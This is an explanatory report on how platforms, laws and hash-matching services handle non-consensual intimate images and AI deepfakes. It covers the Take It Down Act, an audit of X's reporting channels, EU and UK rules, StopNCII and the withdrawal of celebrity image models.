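If an hour of exposure is ten times as harmful as an hour of wrongful hiding, hiding a reported picture immediately is better as long as more than one report in 11 is valid. Reddit took action on 49.7% of the 137,536 reports of non-consensual intimate media it received in the first half of 2025. If those decisions were roughly right, about half of the reports were valid, and hiding is better whenever exposure is more harmful than wrongful hiding, a condition that sexual images easily meet. But the share of valid reports would probably fall if people learned that a report hides any picture immediately, so a platform should stop hiding pictures automatically for accounts that repeatedly file false reports.

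### When the AI service hosts no public copy

These forms are for pictures that someone has posted. If the classmate learns of the fake before the student posts it, she has no post to report and no link to give.

Many chatbots and image generators have a button beside each output for reporting problems, but it appears in the account of the person who made the picture, who has no reason to press it. Even if a friend of the student used it on her behalf, the company might treat the report as a user's opinion of an output rather than a request from the person depicted. It could improve its filters without deleting the picture, answering her or knowing who she is.

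People face the same problem when a chatbot makes false statements about them. They can ask the chatbot about themselves and flag the answer, but this does not necessarily entitle them to a correction, and they cannot flag the answers other people receive.

It is unclear how far the Take It Down Act fills this gap. It covers services open to the public that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, or that regularly publish, host or make available NCII as part of their business. On 20 May 2026 the FTC warned 12 companies offering nudify tools that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving people no way to request removal. In its template for these letters, the FTC (2026) refers to images "appearing on the platform" and says it has not formally determined that a violation occurred. A company that shows each picture only to the customer who made it might argue that it publishes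 nothing. A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot has a stronger argument, because the chatbot is not mainly a forum and the company is not in the business of supplying such images. Harlan and colleagues also consider the Act unclear about AI companies that do not host users' content.

Even if the Act applies, a valid request must help the company find the picture, which the classmate has never seen. A form for people in her position could ask for the photograph she thinks the student used, such as her yearbook portrait, and the approximate date. The company could then use hash matching to search its stored uploads for that photograph and find any pictures made from it, without running facial recognition on every customer's files. This would fail if the student had cropped the portrait heavily or the company had already deleted the upload. Before deleting anything, the company would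 also have to confirm that she is the person in the photograph and ask whether she wants it to preserve the evidence for the police.

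## Deciding on reports and removing content in time

After the classmate in the earlier example reports the picture, the platform has to decide whether to take it down. While the picture stays up, more people can see and save it.

### From report to removal

The platform first checks that the report is complete enough to act on. Staff need to be able to find the picture and know who is complaining and how to contact her. If the link is broken or the signature is missing, they should ask for a correction within hours and keep the case open. Otherwise, when the deadline runs from a valid request, a careless platform could ignore a flawed report and later argue that the deadline never started running.

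Next, staff rank the waiting reports by urgency. Suppose a team can decide ten reports an hour and takes them in order of arrival. If 300 are waiting, a new report waits 30 hours. If more than 480 are waiting, new reports will miss a 48-hour limit. Ranking lets the team deal first with a picture that is spreading fast, shows a child or appears beside the victim's home address, though it doesn't add capacity. View counts alone are a poor guide to urgency, because a fake seen by 30 pupils at the classmate's school may hurt her more than one viewed 10,000 times by strangers.

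The law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live*, advises companies not to put these reports in an ordinary moderation queue. It also advises them to settle which team makes the decision, and who takes over difficult cases, before the first urgent request arrives.

The reviewer then judges whether the picture is intimate, whether it shows the person complaining and whether she agreed to its publication. Consent is usually the hardest to judge, because the platform may have only her word. If she once sent a real photograph to a partner, he may claim that she let him post it. That claim is less plausible if the picture is an AI fake, but the reviewer may not be able to tell that it is fake.

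If the reviewer decides that the picture should come down, the platform should remove it for everyone, along with its thumbnails and search previews, and keep a restricted copy in case the police need it. Staff also look for identical copies, usually by hash matching, and tell the victim and the person who posted the picture about the decision. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), another law firm's advice, recommends keeping records of every request and of the search for copies. A platform needs these records to show that it met a deadline.

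### What delay costs

A simple model illustrates how much speed matters. If half of a picture's remaining views occur every *h* hours, removing it after *t* hours prevents a fraction 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup> of the views that were still to come at the start of those *t* hours.

| Assumed half-life of views | Removal after 6 hours | After 24 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 50% prevented | 6% | 0.4% |
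| 24 hours | 84% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 days | 98% | 93% | 87% |

A 48-hour limit is therefore long for a post that gets most of its audience on the first day, but reasonable for one that people keep finding for weeks.

The legal deadline for removal runs from the victim's report, although people can view the picture as soon as somebody posts it. If the half-life is 24 hours and the classmate finds the fake after three days, it has already had seven eighths of the views it would ever get if left up. Removing it six hours after her report would prevent about 11% of that total, and removing it after 48 hours would prevent about 3%.

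Late removal can still help a victim a great deal. In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, Pfefferkorn writes that victims fear their pictures will come up whenever someone looks them up online. A page that appears in searches for a victim's name may get only a few views a month, but it can keep getting them for years, and one of those viewers may be deciding whether to hire her.

The half-life model also leaves out sharing, which exposes new people who may share the post again. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, modelled this spread under a 24-hour removal limit and found that removal could still reduce the harm from the most harmful posts, even on a platform as fast-moving as Twitter. Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective*, used a social network simulation calibrated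 to real data. Removal within hours significantly reduced people's exposure to illegal content, but removal after longer delays did not. Both models describe public posts, so we can infer little from them about a fake that circulates in a private group chat.

### Whom the Take It Down Act covers

The Take It Down Act requires many platforms in the United States to follow a version of this procedure. It applies to public services that mainly host users' content and to those that regularly make NCII available as part of their business. The second group includes abuse sites whose operators choose the pictures themselves, according to the Act's text in the AGORA policy database (*TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025)*). The Act also covers non-profit organisations, which the FTC usually cannot regulate.

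A valid request must be in writing and contain the signature, location of the picture, good-faith statement and contact details described earlier. The person depicted or her authorised representative must sign it, so a teacher who finds a fake picture of a pupil can't start the time limit for removal without authorisation. The platform's own rules may still let anyone report the picture.

The platform must remove the picture "as soon as possible" after receiving a valid request, and within 48 hours at the latest. Within the same 48 hours, the platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies it knows of, though Orrick notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is still unsettled. Because removal must happen "as soon as possible", a platform that routinely waits until the 47th hour in obvious cases may be breaking the law.

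The Act protects platforms from claims over pictures they remove in good faith, even if the pictures turn out to be lawful. It has no similar protection for leaving a picture up, so a platform in doubt has a reason to remove it. The lack of safeguards against false requests makes this incentive more worrying.

Many harmful outputs fall outside the removal duty. It covers only images and video, so it doesn't help someone whose voice a fraudster has cloned or someone a chatbot has made a false statement about. The Act exempts internet access providers, email, and sites that consist mainly of content their operators selected, such as a news site with a comment section, unless the site's business is NCII. Pfefferkorn points out that bikini and lingerie pictures don't meet the Act's definition of an intimate image. That excludes much of what users asked Grok to make around the start of 2026. An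 AI fake must also be indistinguishable from a real picture to a reasonable person, so an obviously artificial one may not count.

The law is harder to apply to private messages. The Congressional Research Service (2025), in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, an analysis for members of the US Congress, notes that the law does not define "publish". A court might decide that sending a picture to one other person is not publishing it, although at least one federal court has read the term more broadly in a different context. The FTC lists messaging services among the platforms covered and messages among the places where reportable pictures may appear, but the classmate would have difficulty reporting a picture in a group chat she can't open.

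The same analysis raises a more basic doubt about whether platforms must remove deepfakes at all. The Act's criminal provisions treat "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", its term for realistic fakes, as separate offences, but the removal duty mentions only the former. A court that gave the two terms separate meanings could conclude that the duty doesn't cover deepfakes. The better reading is that it does, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The FTC also reads it this way. Platforms might still invoke Section 230, the US law that shields online services from some liability for what users post. The Act doesn't specify how the two laws interact, and companies have had mixed success with this defence against the FTC in other cases.

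### An audit of X before the duty applied

The clearest test of how a platform handles such reports predates the removal duty. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of reporting the same nude pictures to X. One was X's own form for non-consensual nudity, and the other was a copyright notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that requires platforms to respond promptly to valid notices. The study's first author also led the interviews with 13 victims described earlier.

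To avoid using anyone's real images, the researchers generated five pictures of invented women, each nude from the waist up with her face visible. They used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They created ten X accounts, each of which posted all five pictures with hashtags common on pornographic posts, for a total of 50 posts.

The researchers waited at least ten days, which gave X a chance to find the pictures on its own. They then posed as the women and reported the 25 posts from five accounts as non-consensual nudity. About a week later, they reported the 25 posts from the other five accounts as copyright infringement. They sent a separate report for each post and checked for removal for three weeks.

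| | Copyright reports | Non-consensual nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts removed within three weeks | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | None removed |
| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

X's policy at the time was to immediately and permanently suspend anyone who originally posted non-consensual nudity. X did not suspend or notify the five accounts reported for it.

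Reporting a picture through the copyright route could have revealed a real victim's home address to her abuser, because X emailed the complete notice, including the complainant's address, to the account that had posted the picture. In an earlier trial, reporting one copy of a picture did not lead X to remove another, even when the same account had posted both.

X handled the copyright reports in batches, removing all the pictures of each invented woman within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals are closer to five decisions. The difference between the methods is still unlikely to be due to chance. If the other reports also formed five batches and X acted on five of the ten batches at random, it would have a 1 in 252 chance of picking exactly the five copyright batches. The removal rate of zero for the other reports is less precise, because with only five independent decisions the true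 rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence.

### Was it the law?

Li and colleagues conclude that the legal force behind copyright notices explains the gap. Li told Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." Copyright law gives X a strong reason to act, because a platform that ignores a valid notice can lose its protection against damages. Before the Take It Down Act, no federal law required a platform to remove an adult's intimate picture at her request. But the two kinds of report also differed in other ways, so legal force may not explain the whole gap.

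Some of these differences can't explain much. The copyright reports came a week later, but the researchers were still watching the other 25 posts, so a general improvement at X should have removed those too. Both groups used the same pictures, and posts in both averaged only about eight views.

A more serious rival explanation is that the two kinds of report contained different information. The copyright form required a link to the original picture, a street address and a signed legal statement, so a reviewer could check that the post matched the original. In the nudity report, the person reporting claimed to be the one in the picture, but used a new account with no profile photograph. X allowed consensual adult content, and the posts carried hashtags used for ordinary pornography, so a cautious reviewer might have doubted the claim.

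Doubt would explain a refusal or a question better than it explains silence. When the researchers first tried a short copyright notice, X asked for more information, so they lengthened the text. The nudity reports got no response in three weeks. X may have had too few people reviewing nudity reports, or may have reserved those reviewers for posts with larger audiences. It may have staffed the copyright queue because it feared copyright claims. If so, the law mattered because it led X to build a process for handling those claims, and a new law would produce similar results only if X built a similar process for it.

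The audit is weak evidence about other companies. It covered one platform in 2024, used pictures only of young white women, and used accounts with almost no followers. Reddit acted on about half of such reports in the first half of 2025, before the US removal duty was in force. Company policy can evidently lead to removals without a specific federal deadline, though it did not in these 25 cases on X.

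A legal duty also does not guarantee that platforms will handle reports properly. In a 2026 test by the University of Bath, TikTok answered 95.2% of reports about drug-selling accounts by saying that it had found no violation, although the law required it to deal with such content. The comparison is indirect, because the test did not concern AI and reviewers need different evidence to judge a drug seller than to judge a nude picture.

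A copyright owner can sue a platform, but the Take It Down Act's removal duty depends on the FTC to enforce it. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If each missed deadline counted as one violation and the FTC imposed the maximum for one in 1,000, a missed deadline would cost a platform about $53 on average, probably more than reviewing the picture would. If the FTC imposed it for one in 100,000, the average would be about 53 cents.

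### Enforcement since 19 May 2026

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. On 19 May the agency opened a website for complaints about platforms, and the next day it sent its warnings to the 12 nudify companies. It gave them 48 hours to contact the agency about how they would comply.

On 23 September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs people to the complaints website if a platform has not removed a picture or replied within 48 hours. As of early October, the FTC had apparently not sued any platform for missing the deadline. That could mean platforms were complying, investigations were under way or the agency had other priorities.

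Prosecutors have been more visibly active, but they use a different part of the Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish NCII in certain circumstances. That part took effect as soon as the president signed the Act in May 2025. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reported a conviction and two arrests under it by the time the removal duty began. In June 2026, TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) described the seizure of sites that had published fake sexual images and videos. The campaign group NCOSE celebrated the first domain seizures under the Act in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026).

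New York prosecutors took down 12 more sites in September. Cole (2026), in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, reports that they contained sexual imagery using the likenesses of 1,200 people. Seizing a site removes thousands of pictures at once, without requiring each victim to find and report hers. But these sites were devoted to deepfakes, and prosecutors could hardly seize a social network for being slow to remove one picture of a student.

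Sites that ignore removal requests are one reason to keep seizure available. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), a study from before the removal duty applied, describes a deepfake site that had no formal removal process and appeared not to honour copyright notices or Take It Down requests. The forum 4chan explained how to submit both, but its posts disappear within days, so a request is likely to arrive too late to help, and users may already have saved the picture elsewhere.

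The first check of compliance, Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, covered reporting forms but not removals. Reporters examined 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May. They found some way to report synthetic NCII on all but Apple's App Store, where users could report an app for pornography but had no dedicated form for such images. On Bluesky, people apparently had to log in before they could report anything. Having a form does not ensure removal, since X had one in 2024 when it left all 25 reported pictures online.

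Repeating the X audit would be a more direct test, but the Act makes this difficult. Its removal duty covers only identifiable people, so X would not have to remove a picture of an invented woman. A volunteer who let researchers post her picture could not honestly state that she had not consented to its publication. Support organisations that submit real removal requests for victims could instead, with the victims' permission, record when each request arrived and when the picture disappeared.

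Platforms already hold this information but don't have to publish it. Pfefferkorn wants their regular transparency reports to include the number of requests, the share they rejected, the average time to removal and the number of pictures they later restored. She doubts that companies will voluntarily report an average above 48 hours. She also told Indicator that she expects enforcement of the new law to be politically uneven, with few consequences for platforms close to the administration, particularly X, which had the worst result in the only audit.

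### The rules in the European Union and Britain

European law covers more kinds of content than the Take It Down Act but sets no deadline in hours.

| Law | Content covered | Time limit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Intimate images published without consent | 48 hours from a valid request | $53,088 per violation |
| EU Digital Services Act | Any illegal content | None in hours; decisions must be "timely" | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
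| UK Online Safety Act | Illegal content, including intimate image abuse | None in hours; removal must be "swift" | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

The Digital Services Act has applied to platforms of all sizes since February 2024. Under Article 16, anyone can report content they consider illegal, so a teacher who finds a fake of a pupil can report it without the pupil's authorisation. The notice should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location. It should also include the sender's name and email address, unless it reports child sexual abuse. The platform must confirm receipt, decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and tell the sender the result and how to challenge it. It must give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators have approved for their expertise.

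Platforms are generally not liable for illegal content they don't know about. But if a notice lets the platform see that content is illegal without detailed legal analysis, the platform is treated as knowing about it and must act quickly to keep its protection from liability. This is closer to US copyright law than to the Take It Down Act.

The European rules are broad enough to help people harmed by non-sexual content. Someone can report a defamatory post or a cloned voice used in a fraud, provided the content is illegal under EU or national law. But the platform has to work out which law applies, and laws on sexual deepfakes still differ between countries. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise the non-consensual sharing of intimate images, including realistic fakes, by June 2027.

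A flexible deadline can be stricter or looser than a fixed one. If an obvious fake of a schoolgirl is spreading fast, removing it after six hours may not count as timely. If a picture is disputed, the platform can take several days to hear from both sides. But a victim can't tell when a flexible deadline has passed as easily as when a fixed 48-hour deadline has.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to remove illegal content swiftly once they know about it. In February 2026 the government said it would use the Crime and Policing Bill to set a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images shared without consent, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue for platforms that miss it. Until such a limit takes effect, a victim whose image is still online after two days has to argue that the platform has not acted swiftly.

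## Keeping removed images from coming back

Anyone who saved the classmate's picture before the platform removed it can post it again, on the same platform or another. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to look for identical copies on their own services, but she would still have to find and report every posting elsewhere. Platforms can spare her some of this work with hash matching.

### From fingerprint to blocked upload

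Hash matching has four steps:

1. A program computes a short numerical fingerprint, called a hash, from the picture.
2. The person or company holding the hash shares it with platforms, usually through a common database.
3. Each platform computes the hash of every new upload and compares it with the hashes in the database.
4. If two hashes are close enough, the platform blocks the upload or sends it to a reviewer.

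An exact hash, like the number in a signed provenance record, changes completely if anything in the file changes. Exact hashes almost never match the wrong picture, but they miss a copy that a platform has merely compressed. A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks, so similar pictures get similar hashes. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* gives PhotoDNA and PDQ as examples, and many companies use PhotoDNA to find CSAM.

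PDQ, which Facebook published in 2019, gives each picture a hash of 256 bits, each 0 or 1. To compare two hashes, a program counts the positions in which they differ. The short hashes 10110010 and 10010011, for example, differ in two positions. Two hashes match if they differ in no more than a set number of bits, and the recommended limit is about 31. If someone saves the classmate's fake at a lower quality and the new hash differs from the original in 20 bits, the two match. A copy whose hash differs in 60 bits does not match, even if anyone who had seen the original picture would recognise it.

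Hashes of unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits on average. If the bits were as random as coin tosses, two such hashes would differ in 31 bits or fewer less than once in 10<sup>36</sup> comparisons. False matches therefore come mostly from pictures that look alike, such as two shots from the same photo session. Missed copies are the more familiar problem. Harlan and colleagues note that altered pictures may need their own hashes and that edited videos can escape a match.

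### Missed copies and false matches

A platform that raises the threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. Suppose a platform receives a billion uploads, of which 10,000 are copies of pictures in the database. The error rates below are invented.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Copies caught | 9,000 | 9,700 |
| Copies missed | 1,000 | 300 |
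| Other uploads wrongly matched | 100 | 10,000 |
| Share of matches that are right | about 99% | about 49% |

The loose threshold catches 700 more copies but also produces 9,900 more wrong matches. It could still be the better choice if people review the matches before the platform acts, but they would have more than twice as many to review. Without review, about half of the blocked uploads would not be copies of removed images.

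Even a tiny error rate matters when companies scan so many files. Thorn, a non-profit that builds tools for detecting CSAM, reports in its *2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) that it and its partners processed about 1.1 trillion files in six months and found 1.4 million that were suspected CSAM. A tool that wrongly flagged one in a million of those files would produce 1.1 million false alarms. Amazon's mistaken reports about its AI training data show what can happen when a company reports matches before reviewing them.

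Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) lets each platform decide how much human review to do but sets out what should affect that decision. More review is appropriate if the platform has tuned its system to catch as many copies as possible, or if nobody has verified the hashes. Less may be appropriate if the system is reliable and review would delay removal. Platforms should also consider how a mistake would affect the person who posted the picture, such as through a locked account or lost income. They need to examine copies found in other ways, such as through users' reports, to learn what the system misses.

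### StopNCII and Take It Down

StopNCII, a free service that started in 2021, lets adults add hashes of their own pictures to a shared database. The British charity SWGfL runs it alongside its Revenge Porn Helpline, and Meta helped fund and build it. The user selects a picture on her phone or computer, and the software computes the hash there. According to the service's website, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, only the hash leaves her device. The picture must show her nude, semi-nude or engaged in a sexual act. She must be over 18 now, have been at least 18 when the picture was taken, and still have the file.

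A person can use StopNCII before anyone has posted the picture, which a platform's reporting form doesn't allow. This makes it especially useful to someone whose former partner is threatening to publish a photograph. StopNCII also accepts AI-made pictures, although Harlan and colleagues think its wording suggests leaked private photographs and should mention AI fakes explicitly.

ITV News' *'Life-saving work'* (2024) reports that when a picture matches a hash, the participating platform sends it to its moderators, who can then remove or block it. Some check is necessary because nobody at StopNCII has seen the picture. A malicious user could submit the hash of an adult performer's lawful work, or of a news photograph. A moderator would recognise the news photograph as a mistake, but could not tell from the performer's picture whether she had agreed to its publication.

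The companies participating in StopNCII in 2024 included TikTok, Meta, Snap, OnlyFans and Pornhub, and Bluesky joined in 2025. Harlan and colleagues point out that most platforms have not joined, and that StopNCII can't find pictures for a victim or detect them in private or encrypted messages. Crockett, one of the three authors, advises StopNCII, which makes the paper's account of these limits more persuasive than its praise.

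The file requirement could exclude the classmate, because she has nothing to hash if a friend has only shown her the fake on his phone. A platform that has already removed the picture has the file, and Meta has said it will send StopNCII the hashes of the non-consensual images it removes. The FTC advises other platforms to consider doing the same. Another advantage of hashes from platforms is that a moderator has already judged the picture.

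If the classmate was under 18 when the student made the picture, she needs a different service, NCMEC's Take It Down, which is older than the US law of the same name. It also computes the hash on the user's device and sends only the hash. An adult can use it for a picture from her childhood. Awareness · Rights · Resources, an online directory of help services, lists Meta, TikTok, Snap, OnlyFans and Pornhub among Take It Down's partners.

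In Britain, the children's charity NSPCC runs a third service, Report Remove, with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds CSAM online and has it removed.

| Service | Who can use it | What leaves the user's device | Who checks the picture before platforms get the hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| StopNCII | Adults, for pictures of themselves as adults | Only the hash | Nobody, if a victim submits it |
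| Take It Down | Anyone, for pictures of themselves under 18 | Only the hash | Nobody |
| Report Remove | Under-18s in Britain | The picture | IWF analysts |

Report Remove also sends platforms only a hash, as CARE's *Children report record numbers of online sextortion attempts* (2026) explains. Platforms can trust this hash more because an analyst has looked at the picture, but the child has to let a stranger see the picture. IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online 'sextortion'* (2026) gives 1,894 reports for 2025, 66% more than the year before. Analysts confirmed CSAM in 1,175 of them.

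A growing number of these reports involve suspected AI fakes. *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, a notice from the English child-safeguarding board ESCB, cites IWF figures of 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

### What 4 million protected images means

In November 2024, SWGfL announced that StopNCII had protected more than 1 million images. A year later, UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) put the total at 2 million images from over 785,000 cases, or about two and a half per case. On 25 November 2026 the total was 4 million, according to a headline on Swiggle, a children's search engine that SWGfL runs.

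SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect Over 1,000,000 Images Online* explains that the first milestone counted the hashes that people had created. These totals don't show how many uploads were blocked, because a hash makes a difference only if someone tries to post the picture on a participating platform, and many of the pictures may never have reached the internet. The 2025 announcement doesn't report how many matches platforms found. StopNCII's website mentions more than 300,000 removed images, but sites took those down because helpline staff asked them to.

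No independent study appears to have measured whether hashed pictures reappear less often. In its *Statement* (2026), Ofcom describes hash matching as effective for detecting NCII and expects wider use to reduce it materially, but the announcement cites no measured fall in NCII. Checking every upload against a list of hashes would plausibly stop some copies.

There is better evidence that scanning affects how much abuse companies find. The IWF reports that when the legal basis for voluntary CSAM scanning in the European Union was in doubt in 2020, reports from EU-based services fell by 58% in 18 weeks. The IWF rightly adds that this did not mean there was less abuse. Likewise, a rise in matches would not show that fewer copies were circulating. The legal basis lapsed again between April and July 2026, and the current exemption from EU privacy rules runs until April 2028.

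### Britain's hash-matching rules

Joining StopNCII is voluntary in most countries. Since 30 September 2026, Ofcom's codes of practice in Britain have recommended that certain services use hash matching to detect NCII, with a database at least as good as StopNCII's. A service may choose another method, but Ofcom (2026) expects it to prove that the method works equally well.

By 26 October Ofcom had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several were connecting to StopNCII. Several others had blocked visitors from Britain, which does not stop people abroad from viewing the images. Ofcom had also opened investigations into the providers of two pornography services, which it did not name.

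An Ofcom official, Jess Smith, told ITV News that under the new recommendation a victim needs to report a picture only once. STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* quotes a campaigner who objects that women still feel they have to trawl the internet for pictures of themselves. Both have a point, because one hash can replace many reports of the same picture, but only if the victim has found the picture and the sites hosting it take part.

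### A new fake has a new fingerprint

Hash matching works better against leaked photographs than against AI fakes. If a former partner has three private photographs, three hashes can cover them. But the student can upload the classmate's yearbook portrait to a nudify tool again and get a different picture within minutes. Unless the new picture closely resembles the first, its hash will be far outside the matching threshold. Blocking all the images alleged in the Wyoming lawsuit could take thousands of hashes, and someone would first need a copy of every image.

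Hashes remain useful against the people who spread a fake. The members of the group chat who saved the student's picture may have no wish to make another, and whoever uploads it to a public site is posting a copy. How much synthetic NCII consists of such copies is unknown, but a simple calculation shows what else matters. Suppose that

- 60% of uploads are copies of earlier pictures;
- the database holds hashes for 30% of those copies;
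- half of these uploads go to participating platforms;
- matching catches 90% of what it should.

Matching would then stop 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 8%, of all uploads. On these assumptions, better algorithms would help much less than wider use. Raising the catch rate to 99% would increase the share stopped to only about 9%, while either doubling the share of copies with a hash or getting every platform to take part would increase it to about 16%.

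Wider use can't depend on victims alone, since many of those Umbach and colleagues surveyed had told nobody about the abuse. StopNCII might suit some of them because nobody at the service looks at the picture, but they would have to know it exists. Hashes that platforms contribute after a removal also protect people who have never heard of StopNCII.

### Searching for a face or a voice

To catch a new fake, a platform has to look for the person's likeness rather than a particular image. In October 2025, YouTube began offering a tool that does this, called likeness detection, to creators in its revenue-sharing programme. Creators who sign up provide an identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube then compares that face with those in new uploads and shows possible matches to the creator, who can ask for a video to be removed.

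A face match is much weaker evidence of abuse than a hash match. A hash match indicates a copy of a known abusive picture, but a face match may also turn up interviews, news reports and the person's own videos, so someone must judge each result. False matches add to the work. If a platform receives 10 million videos a day and wrongly matches a given face once in a million comparisons, each enrolled person will get about ten false alerts a day.

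The loss of privacy is also greater. To find one person, the platform has to analyse the faces of everyone who appears in the uploads, most of whom never signed up. It also has to store facial data for those who did, and European data protection law gives special protection to biometric data that identifies people. The identity check is unwelcome but necessary, because without it a stalker could enrol as his victim and be alerted whenever she appeared in a video.

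Sharing such data between platforms would increase these risks. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* warns that companies are already moving from sharing hashes to sharing usernames, web addresses and other identifiers, which raises the risk of misidentifying people. Such a mistake can affect a person on many platforms, whereas a wrong hash can block a picture on them.

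Providing a face scan may be worth it for a public figure whose face scammers use in advertisements every week. It is less attractive to the classmate, who would have to provide the scan before anything had happened to her. She also did not qualify for YouTube's tool at its launch, and the tool could not detect a fake in a group chat. Similarly, voice matching could find a cloned voice in a posted video but not in a phone call to a bank.

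### The NO FAKES Act

A bill in the US Senate would give everyone a legal right over realistic AI copies of their face and voice. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) describes the current version, which senators introduced on 20 May 2026 after several earlier attempts. Only the person depicted could authorise a highly realistic computer-generated replica, and the right could pass to heirs for up to 70 years after death. People could sue over unauthorised replicas, and liability would range from $5,000 per work for individuals to $750,000 per work for online services that fail to comply.

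The bill would fill a large gap in the Take It Down Act, which does not cover cloned voices or non-sexual fakes. According to Tech Times, it would also require platforms to monitor for replicas instead of only removing them on request. Hash matching could catch most copies of a replica that someone has already reported, but platforms would need face or voice matching, with the drawbacks described above, if they must also find new replicas.

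Monitoring is harder to justify here than for NCII because many realistic replicas are lawful, including some satire and some documentary scenes. The penalties would also push platforms to remove videos. If a platform thought there was a 1% chance that a video would cost it $750,000, the expected cost would be $7,500, far more than it earns from most videos.

Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in June. A few senators had raised free-speech concerns but thought they could resolve them before the full Senate voted. The bill would also have to pass the House before the president could sign it.

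### Taking a picture out of search results

When a site refuses to remove a picture, a victim can ask search engines to delete the page or image from their indexes, the lists they draw results from. Google's *Transparency Report* says in its figures on CSAM that Google can remove results but cannot remove anything from the site itself. People with the link can still open the page, and other search engines may still list it. SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* treats reduced visibility as a fallback for pictures the helpline cannot get removed.

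Delisting the image from search results can be a valuable fallback. An employer who looks up the classmate's name is unlikely to visit an obscure abuse site directly, so a search result may be the only way he would find the fake. Delisting protects her much less from the pupils at her school, who got the picture from one another.

Delisting usually applies to one web address, so a site can undo it by moving the picture to a new page, and the victim then has to fill out the form again. Hash matching lets the search engine recognise the picture wherever it appears. In September 2025, Google announced that it would use StopNCII's hashes in Search within months. O'Brien, in *Google will use hashes to find and remove nonconsensual intimate imagery*, reported the plan and noted that the company had been slower to join than much of the industry. Since February 2026, Google has also let people request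 the removal of several images at once, so a victim has fewer forms to fill out but still has to find the images first.

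## Cutting off the tools and services behind the abuse

Taking down a picture doesn't shut down the tool that made it. The student in the earlier example can make another fake of his classmate as long as he can find a nudify tool, pay for it and load its website. Each step depends on companies that could refuse to take part. If they refuse, he may give up or switch to another tool. The more abuse moves to other tools or sites, which is called displacement, the less these measures achieve.

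| What can be withdrawn | Who decides | What operators and users turn to instead |
|---|---|---|
| Models that depict a real person | Model-sharing sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face | Torrents, file-sharing services, private chat groups |
| App listings | Apple and Google | Apps with innocent names, websites, bots on the messaging service Telegram |
| Advertisements | Meta, Google, Apple and other sellers of advertising | New advertiser accounts, spam, paid promoters |
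| Search results | Google, Microsoft and Yahoo | Articles that list the "best" tools |
| Card payments | Card networks and payment processors | Cryptocurrency, in-app currencies, go-betweens |
| Web hosting and domain names | Hosting companies and domain registrars | Another provider or a spare domain |
| Permission to supply the tool | Legislatures and courts | A company registered abroad |

### Models of real people

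People who run an image model on their own computer can add a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small file that adapts the model to depict a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that making one can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Anyone can then download the file instead of making their own.

Researchers found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people. Of these, 34,439 came from Civitai, where they collected every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. The Civitai models had been downloaded 14.9 million times. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate set of 2,083 models labelled by hand, 96% depicted women.

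The total counts all models of real people, not only those made for NCII. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but they had a reason to avoid such tags because Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people. It did not clearly ban the models that could make those pictures, so an uploader could advertise a model with a clothed portrait, and anyone who downloaded it could use it to make sexual images.

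Banning the busiest uploaders would have achieved little. The most prolific uploader had shared 975 models, less than 3% of the total, and about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one. Banning the models themselves had more potential, and Civitai removed models of real people in May 2025.

Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, looked for the effects on 4chan. In 282,154 comments from 9 June to 21 November 2025, they found a brief rise in mentions of models and other resources in July and August, which they interpret as possible displacement from Civitai. This is weak evidence because their data begin after the removal, so there is no baseline.

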